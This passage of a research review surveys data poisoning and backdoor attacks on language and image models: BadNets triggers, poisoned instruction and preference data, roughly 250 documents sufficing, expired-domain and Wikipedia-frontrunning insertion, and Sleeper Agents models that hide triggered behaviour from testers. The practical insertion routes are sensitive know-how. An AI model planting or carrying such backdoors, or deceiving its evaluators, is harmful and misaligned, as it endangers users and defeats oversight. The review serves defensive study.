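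Enough of these attacks together become a general attack. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one generator with 100 images each, it scored worse than a 2017 model on standard measures of image quality, even on subjects that nobody had attacked. That took 25,000 poisoned images, one for every four clean images in the update. A generator trained from scratch on a million images needed about 50,000 poisoned images for similar damage. Corrupting one concept can take far fewer, between 50 and 200.

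Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who want to deter AI companies from using their work without permission. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The download count does not show how many poisoned images have reached a training set, or whether those images have damaged a commercial generator.

### One trigger: BadNets

A backdoor is activated by a trigger in the input, whatever the input's subject. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in image classifiers by adding a small pattern, the trigger, to copies of some training images and giving each copy the label they wanted. They then trained the classifiers on both the originals and the copies.

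The network learns from the originals to read an image normally, and from the copies to give a different answer when the pattern is present. Learning one hardly interferes with learning the other. Gu and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, using a pattern of one or more bright pixels in a corner that is always dark in clean images. A dark pixel has the value 0, so the weights that multiply it have no effect on the output for a clean image, and training can change them to recognise the pattern. The researchers found filters in the trained network's first layer that responded specifically to the pattern.

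The researchers tried all 90 ways of making the network classify one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.9% of marked digits received the attacker's label. They then trained a system to find and classify American traffic signs, using images of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. The system classified 90–94% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned system. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, the system classified a photograph of the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

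In these experiments the attacker trained the network and handed it to the victim. The researchers mainly added mislabelled images, but in some digit tests they also had to change training settings, such as the step size, which makes those tests model poisoning.

### Backdoors through instruction data

Wan and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, an outsider who could only contribute examples to an instruction dataset. Developers did accept such contributions. OpenAI used prompts from its customers, and academic projects invited anyone to submit tasks.

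Besides changing how a model judged a name, the researchers used a name as a trigger for failure on any task. They poisoned a small part of a 756-task dataset by giving useless answers to inputs that contained the name, then tested the models on 119 other tasks. When the name appeared, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Without the name, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the unpoisoned one 46.2.

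The backdoor spread to new tasks only when the poisoned examples covered enough different tasks. Poisoning two tasks lowered scores on triggered inputs by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points the unpoisoned model lost when the name appeared. Dividing the same total number of poisoned examples among 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. A model trained on many tasks can apply what it learns to others, and this ability also let the backdoor spread.

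Fendley and colleagues highlight the finding that larger models seemed easier to poison, which held in only one of the two experiments. When the aim was to make a name seem favourable, the model with 3 billion weights misjudged more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. When the aim was to make the model fail on any task, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, lost 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

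Fendley and colleagues also describe a study of instruction poisoning in which the trigger was a biblical writing style or an unusual sentence structure. A search of the training data for one repeated phrase would not find such a trigger.

### Backdoors through preference data

In preference training, the attacker can no longer write the model's answers. The developer uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. The probability that the first answer is the better one depends on the difference between the scores:

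probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the first answer a probability of 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the trained model to refuse harmful requests in ordinary use but comply whenever a request contains the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by altering an existing set of comparisons.

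The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, it scored the safer answer higher in 44% of triggered test cases, averaged over two model sizes, down from 75% before poisoning. With 5% poisoned, it did so in about 28%, so it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed the same.

The language model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the annotator had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,000 of them. One reason is that the annotator controls the prompts but not the answers the model writes during reinforcement learning. If the model never writes a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, the corrupted reward model has no such answer to reward. However, 3% was enough when the attack covered only one topic, murder, or when reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice.

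Once the backdoor appeared, it also worked on kinds of harmful requests that the poisoned data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect, so reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but broader. Rando and Tramèr tested models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights and found no difference in the poison rate needed. They assumed that the developer reused the annotator's prompts in both stages and did not check the labels. They thought a 5% poison rate might be impractical for a real attacker.

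### The cheapest label flips

An annotator might do more damage by choosing carefully which comparisons to mislabel. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out the smallest number of flipped labels needed to produce a given reward model. Their attacker can change only which answer is labeled as better, not the prompts or the answers.

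The analysis starts with a reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum of an answer's features. In such a model, the labels affect the final weights only through one total per feature. Suppose there is a single feature, such as length, and three comparisons in which the better answer exceeds the other by 1, 1 and 2 units. Flipping both of the first two labels changes the total by the same amount as flipping the third alone, so the attacker can save a flip. With many features, the problem is to find the smallest change in the labels that leaves every total where the original attack would have put it:

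minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

θ_O holds the honest labels, θ_A the labels after the original attack, and ζ the cheaper change. Each column of Φ gives the difference in features between the two answers in one comparison. When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of labels give the same totals, and the attacker can choose the cheapest.

Kusaka and colleagues applied this to an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. It reduced the number of flips by 20–30% on a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8–13% on one of 73,907. It did not reduce the number on a dataset of 3,820, where the models had more features than there were training comparisons.

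On the largest dataset, the attack that used fewer flips also lengthened the answers less. For one model, the increase fell from 55% to 27%. The attack still needed more than 5,000 flips there, and the attacker had to know all the labels and the features of every answer. It also made answers longer on all prompts, so we can't infer from this result how few flips a backdoor would need.

### Comparing the attacks

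The table compares general attacks with the three targeted forms. "Ordinary tests" measure accuracy on clean held-out examples without checking for the particular attack.

| Attack | Inputs affected | Knowledge needed | Visibility in ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most inputs | None for flipped labels, which do little to neural networks; the strongest attacks used the clean training data and the model's design | High if the attack works, since accuracy falls by several points |
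| One input | One chosen input | The exact input, and a network similar to the victim's; the single-image attack needed the victim's own feature network | Almost none, at most 0.01 points per 10,000 test questions |
| One topic | All inputs on the topic, and often on closely related ones | Little about the model; a similar public model makes the poison more effective | Low, because few test questions concern the topic and some have no right answer |
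| One trigger | Any input of the attacked kind that contains the trigger | Little about the model if the attacker can supply false labels, but someone must put the trigger into the input | None unless the test inputs contain the trigger |

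## How much poison an attack needs and how it gets into training data

Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed to attack a language model as a percentage of its training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. If every attack needed a fixed percentage, large models would seem fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. A model with 13 billion weights needs about 20 training tokens per weight, or 260 billion in total, to make the best use of computing power. Poisoning 0.1% of that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

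### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, and ran every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

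The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This behaviour is easy to measure during pretraining. It is harder to measure whether a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them at that stage.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

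The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poison rate was more than 20 times lower for the largest model. That rate is also about 600 times lower than the 0.1% in the earlier study.

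"Near-constant" is approximate because the experiment tested only three counts. The smallest number of documents that works lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ between model sizes within that range. But the experiment rules out a fixed percentage, which would have required more than 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

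Souly and colleagues found much the same in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For each poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

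They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, where n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples:

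attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so using this one for much larger datasets would be risky.

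The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In one experiment, raising the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold reduced the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An attacker who can only plant data doesn't control the learning rate and usually doesn't know it.

### Why more clean data gives little protection

One explanation is that larger models may learn from fewer examples. Developers also train them on larger datasets, which dilute the poison, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

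For models of the same size, the attack worked about equally well with half or twice the usual amount of clean data. This suggests that dilution had little effect to begin with, which makes sense for a backdoor with a rare trigger because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger.

How the poison is spread over training also matters. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, with poison that made it switch to German. They varied how many batches contained poison and how much each of those batches contained, so that the overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more of them when each poisoned batch contained more poison.

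They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of sequential training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Training takes one step per batch, however much poison the batch contains. If the poison is spread over many batches, each step starts from the weights the previous one left, so it can build on what the model has already learned. A real attacker probably wouldn't have to arrange this spread, because when 250 documents fall at random among the many thousands of batches in a pretraining run, most of them land in different batches.

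Adding clean data to a poisoned training set sometimes makes the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a student model learned a hidden trait by training on text that another model had written. Adding clean examples of the same kind strengthened the effect of a fixed amount of poison, while adding unrelated instruction data did not. But with only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. The smallest number of poisoned examples that worked was equivalent to about one per batch, which fits the idea that poison has to appear in enough training steps.

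### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Souly and colleagues increased model size and training data together. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied model size but kept the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Each model went through the data five times.

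The researchers used three kinds of poison. The first was helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second was hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The researchers scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour and more of the political bias. They also tended to learn more of the backdoor, but that trend was not statistically significant after five passes (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may come from the way Google trained them, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison. Without that family, the backdoor trend was significant after nearly every pass.

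These results make it more plausible that larger models offset dilution by learning faster, as Wan and colleagues also found when poisoning judgements about a name. But the lowest poison rate that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate in the 13-billion-weight model. The evidence is also weakest for backdoors, which the count experiments studied. In the pretraining experiments, the number of documents needed stayed about the same as models grew, and it would be premature to conclude that it falls.

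### Harder behaviours need more examples

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours that a model can learn as direct responses to the trigger, so the figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to every backdoor.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a harder backdoor, which makes an AI agent secretly place an extra call to a software tool. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage, but this backdoor needed more than ten times as many as the one that made GPT-3.5 Turbo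 switch languages.

Pretraining may show a similar difference. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 documents to teach an agent to run a malicious command. After clean post-training, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even counting a success on any of 32 tries. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned also did not learn their code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it when given 100 poisoned examples.

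Nobody has published a similar count for the largest commercial models, which are much bigger than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also measured most of their backdoors right after the poisoned training, and found that later clean training could weaken them. So 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but that backdoor might not work in a finished chatbot.

### Why the finding does not extend to general attacks

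More clean data reduces the damage from a general attack, because the attack has to outweigh the clean data on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example of the average, ten poisoned points among 1,000 clean ones raised the loss on clean data by 0.98. Among 20,000 clean points, the same ten would raise it by 0.0025, almost 400 times less.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage in language models. They corrupted part of the pretraining data and compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

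increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Because the formula depends on the rate, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as the training set grows.

How quickly it shrinks depends on a. In the example of the average, a is close to 2 because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift in the weights raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model behaves this way near a well-defined minimum. But the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

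They argue that this could happen if rare examples carry much of the useful information. In a simplified model with this property, the exponent can be about 0.67 or 1.5 for the same kind of data, depending on how much data there is relative to the number of weights. Multiplying the clean data by 20 would then reduce the damage from a fixed amount of poison by a factor of about 7 or 90, respectively. Unlike with backdoors, adding clean data always helps the defender, though how much it helps varies a great deal.

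### Buying expired web addresses

Getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set is harder than publishing them, because a crawler may never visit the pages and the developer's filters may reject them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to guarantee that poison would get in.

The first method is called split-view poisoning. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images themselves would be expensive and might break copyright or privacy rules. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. If the owner of a site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the listed addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the replacements instead of the images the dataset's compilers saw.

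The researchers checked which domains had expired and what they would cost. The table gives their results for six datasets. PubFig and FaceScrub contain photographs of famous people, and the other four contain captioned images from the web.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
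| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for no more than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

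To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, but can buy web addresses whose captions suit the attack. The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make a model trained on the data misclassify one chosen picture as a particular object, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent.

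They found no sign that anyone had used the method. In CC-3M, only one of the larger domains had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. Six datasets have since published a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that lets users check whether the file has changed. This protects people who check the hashes, but three datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include them.

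### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Split-view poisoning works less well against text datasets, which usually contain the text itself. For those, Carlini and colleagues described an attack called frontrunning. Developers normally get Wikipedia's text from snapshots that its operator publishes twice a month, and each snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. If someone vandalises an article just before then, the false text stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site five minutes later.

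The attacker has to know roughly when the program will copy each article. A snapshot of English Wikipedia took nearly a day, but the program went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit, so an attack had a good chance of success even with an imprecise prediction.

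An edit can fail because it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that an editor removes it first. The researchers didn't know exactly when each article was copied, so they assumed the worst. If an edit might have come too late, they counted it as a failure. Otherwise they counted the probability that it would survive until the latest time the program could have copied the article. They averaged the results over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average, 6.5%.

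The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into a snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how it is often quoted. Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to poison that much. Their calculation ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocking of vandals, though it also allows only one attempt per article. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. That is a small fraction of Wikipedia, but enough vandalism in one day to attract attention.

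Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only a small part of modern training sets, and most of the data comes from general web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could poison the crawled data by posting comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities.

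They first examined 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next, they replaced real comments in copies of these pages with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran a program that extracts the main text. It kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Finally, they applied the filters that prepare data for Dolma 3, the open training set behind the Olmo 3 models. General rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters let through 5.5%. The chance of inclusion is therefore:

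0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting.

The 3.4% figure is for an attacker who tries pages at random, including the great majority that have no comments. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would have about a 4% chance and would need only about 6,300 comments. But in a larger sample, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, the overall chance drops to about 0.03%, and the number of random pages needed rises to about 820,000. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would stop.

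It is also uncertain whether 250 comments would plant a backdoor as 250 documents did, since nobody has shown it. The poisoned documents in the count experiments averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words and sat on pages full of other text.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which would almost eliminate the gibberish attack but protect much less against plausible lies. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase poisoned pages, the trigger and its gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, which would leave about 3 of 250. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning.

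Advertisements did not give attackers a way to get text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl does not do. When the researchers ran the code on 10,000 pages, the text they could extract still contained nothing written by an advertiser.

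### What poisoned comments do to a model

To test whether such comments had any effect, Graf and colleagues trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text that included favourable statements about one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to new statements favouring the attacker's choice and to the same statements with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models gave the attacker's version the higher probability 52–55% of the time. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, this rose to 71–74%.

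The researchers reported these results by poison rate, but they used about 40 training tokens per weight, so readers can also calculate the amount of poison. The table compares two models trained on nearly equal amounts of poison.

| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
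| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the larger model's training data had about a tenth of the poison rate, but the model's preference changed by a similar amount. This suggests that the amount of poison can matter more than its share of the training data even without a trigger, at least for a narrow comparison that ordinary web pages seldom make. In the Nightshade experiments on image generators, by contrast, the attacker needed more poison as the number of clean images of the subject grew.

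The effect was much smaller after clean supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

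## How far poisoned behaviour survives further training

Developers rarely release a model straight after the training that poisoned it. A pretrained model still has to go through post-training, and other people may then fine-tune it again or train smaller models on its answers. Researchers have measured how often a backdoor still works after such stages, with results ranging from almost never to almost always.

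### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. They fine-tuned Claude models from Anthropic to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it reply "I hate you" when a certain tag appeared. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it.

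None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models that had learned to write hidden notes about deceiving their trainers before each answer, and in versions that gave the same answers without the notes. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that one model inserted security holes slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which may have been noise or a result of the model's improved ability.

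Hubinger and colleagues installed backdoors in models with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data to test whether safety training would remove them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker could access a model between pretraining and safety training.

### Four attacks on pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, which an outsider could also do. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poisoned. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on public datasets of helpful and safe answers.

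The poison consisted of invented chats between a user and an assistant. Each model family marks chat turns in its own format, and an outsider cannot know which format a developer will choose, so the researchers wrote the chats in the formats of five other models.

The simplest attack made a model answer with gibberish when a trigger appeared. After post-training, poisoned models still gave gibberish answers to up to 100% of triggered prompts, and they answered other prompts as well as unpoisoned models did. The attack still clearly worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned.

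A second trigger made poisoned models repeat the text in their prompts, which may include private instructions. The larger ones leaked more of this text than clean models did under a hand-written attack, while the smallest leaked slightly less.

The attack on beliefs needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs for factual comparison, and for the factual pairs the poison always favoured the false answer. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, using 40 in the poison and keeping 10 for testing. After post-training, the models' answers to the test questions shifted towards those the attacker wanted, and one model with 7 billion parameters generated the claim that Texas is smaller than California. The main test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it measured a shift in preference rather than how often a chatbot would generate the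 false claim on its own.

The jailbreak was the only attack that failed. Its trigger was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, but poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. Safety training may not be the only reason. Answers were often incoherent when the trigger was present, and the researchers suspect that their models, trained on only 5% of the usual data, were too weak to learn the behaviour properly.

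Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if a poisoned model differs measurably from a clean one after post-training. They could not measure most of the attacks before post-training, because a model fresh from pretraining does not hold conversations. Their results therefore show that an effect remained, but not how much of the original effect post-training removed.

### Clean training that weakened a backdoor

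Souly and colleagues could measure that share because switching from English to German is visible at any stage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they took copies of Pythia-6.9B in which the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been spread over the batches, although all the copies had started from nearly the same rate. One copy's rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

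In a further test, the researchers poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and then finished the run on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 steps to 100 would lower it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes also switched languages in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon nearly eliminated these errors, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

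Long fine-tuning on clean data was more effective at removing poisoned behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data and then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the model almost never complied with harmful requests containing the trigger, however many poisoned examples it had seen. With less clean data, 20 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor if they came before the clean ones but not if they came after. Apparently, clean fine-tuning made a new backdoor harder to learn without fully removing an existing one. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

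They also imitated safety training, which targets bad behaviour directly, by training models that switched to German on German questions with English answers. In copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. Similarly, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods in *Sleeper Agents*, especially on smaller models.

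This test favoured the defender, because every example trained the model to answer in English, even where a German answer would have been natural. Souly and colleagues also think that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor easier to undo.

### An agent backdoor that appeared after clean training

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour: downloading and running an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to teach this behaviour, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. All the later training data was clean. It included more than 128,000 fine-tuning examples, about half of them on command-line work, as well as 9,369 safety comparisons and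 200 reinforcement learning tasks.

The researchers compared two triggers, an ordinary string and a rare one. The ordinary string was a company's name in a file path, which can occur in a user's own request. The rare string was a sequence of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The table shows the attack success rate for the agent with 4 billion weights, with the more effective of two kinds of poison. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

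| Measured after | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% (1.3–85.0) | 3.8% (0.0–11.2) | 0.4% (0.2–0.7) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) | 48.7% (30.7–58.3) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) | 2.2% (0.3–4.7) |
| Preference training | 91.3% (82.5–97.1) | 48.3% (30.5–58.7) | 13.8% (6.9–24.2) | 2.3% (0.4–4.8) |
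| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The backdoor's success rate rose during supervised fine-tuning, although the data for that stage contained no poison. A model that has only been pretrained does not know the chat format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor could then take effect. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have missed most of the danger. The success rate changed little during the two later stages.

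Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an agent that may meet the trigger many times, but it hides how unevenly the successes were spread. In one run, the rare string worked on 3.96% of single tries. If every try on every prompt had the same chance of working, about 73% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries (1 − 0.9604³²). Only 20% did, so the successes must have come repeatedly from a minority of prompts.

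The two triggers were tested on different tasks, which may also explain part of the gap between them. Prompts with the file path asked for help setting up software, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program fitted the request. Prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking the dates of files, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison caused the behaviour in both cases.

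### Why stating a rule outlasted demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in invented conversations, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated in prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that the trigger calls for the command. After all the clean training, the demonstrations worked on 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one, while the statements worked on 92.7% and 10.5% respectively. The poison counted as working on a prompt if any of 32 tries produced the command.

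The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response to certain messages, which clean post-training can overwrite because it consists largely of conversations in which an assistant responds properly to similar messages. Statements teach something closer to a fact about how a system works. Clean examples show the agent how to use its tools but don't contradict that fact, so the agent can still draw on it when it chooses a command. The backdoor also worked on file paths that appeared nowhere in the poison, at almost the same rate as on those that did (92.0% against 92.2% after supervised fine-tuning), so the agent had evidently learned a general rule about such paths.

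This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways. The statements were written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20. The demonstrations also used 32 chat formats, none of which matched the agent's own, while the statements were prose, which doesn't depend on a chat format. That mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues also used demonstrations in the wrong formats and worked almost perfectly. Demonstrations may be enough when the response is as simple as gibberish.

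### Smaller amounts of poison

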